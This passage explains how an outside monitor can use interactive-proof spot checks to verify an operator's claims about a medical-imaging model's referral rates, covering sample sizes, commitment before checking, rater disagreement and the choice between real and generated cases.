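Couteau and colleagues mainly study *interactive proofs*, in which a powerful but untrusted party convinces a weaker one that a claim is true. Here the operator makes a claim about some quantity of its model, and the monitor checks the claim with far fewer evaluations than it would need to measure that quantity directly.

The simplest version is a spot check. Suppose the operator claims that it refers 10% of benign lesions with pen marks, and the monitor wants to know whether this is right to within about 5 percentage points. To measure the rate alone, the monitor would need to run roughly 400 photographs through the model. With the operator's help, it can do the following:

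1. The monitor chooses 400 photographs and sends them to the operator.
2. The operator runs the model on all of them and reports every decision.
3. The monitor checks that the reported decisions add up to about 10%.
4. It picks 59 of the photographs at random, runs those through the model itself and compares the answers.

If the operator has misstated the rate for these photographs by 5 points or more, at least 20 of the 400 answers must be false, and the 59 checks have a more than 95% chance of catching at least one. The operator must commit to all its answers before it learns which ones the monitor will check.

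The monitor saves more work when it needs more precision. It would need about 9,600 evaluations to measure a rate to within 1 percentage point, but about 300 checks are enough to catch an operator that misstates the rate by that much. In general, if *g* is the error the monitor wants to detect, the operator's work grows with $1/g^2$ and the monitor's with $1/g$. Couteau and colleagues prove that no method can do fundamentally better. Their more elaborate protocols mainly reduce how much data the operator and monitor have to send each other.

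Many audit questions can be answered with rates of this kind. To compare referral rates for marked and unmarked lesions, the monitor checks the shares of all lesions that are marked, marked and referred, unmarked, and unmarked and referred. Rates for rare characteristics need to be more precise. If only 2.5% of lesions have ink, an error of 1 percentage point in that share would make any comparison useless.

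When people have to judge each answer, such as whether a comment is hateful, they will sometimes honestly disagree. The method can tolerate this if the error to be detected is more than twice the average disagreement. For example, if the operator's and monitor's raters give opposite answers for 2% of comments, the monitor can at best detect errors of more than 4 percentage points.

For these proofs, the monitor must still be able to run the model on the cases it checks, and the operator must not change the model after learning which cases are in the audit. If the interface the monitor queries runs a different model from the one used on patients' photographs, the proof will be valid for the wrong model. One way to detect this is to compare some of the interface's answers with the results patients received.

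The monitor also has to collect the photographs. Couteau and colleagues prove that, with cases from a real population, the number of fresh cases must generally grow with $1/g^2$, however much the operator helps. Computer-generated cases avoid this requirement because the monitor needs to generate only the ones it checks. But the result is then established only for the generated cases, and simulations by Zaccour and colleagues show that artificial records can badly misrepresent real gaps. For the pen marks, a monitor would be wise to collect the 400 real photographs.
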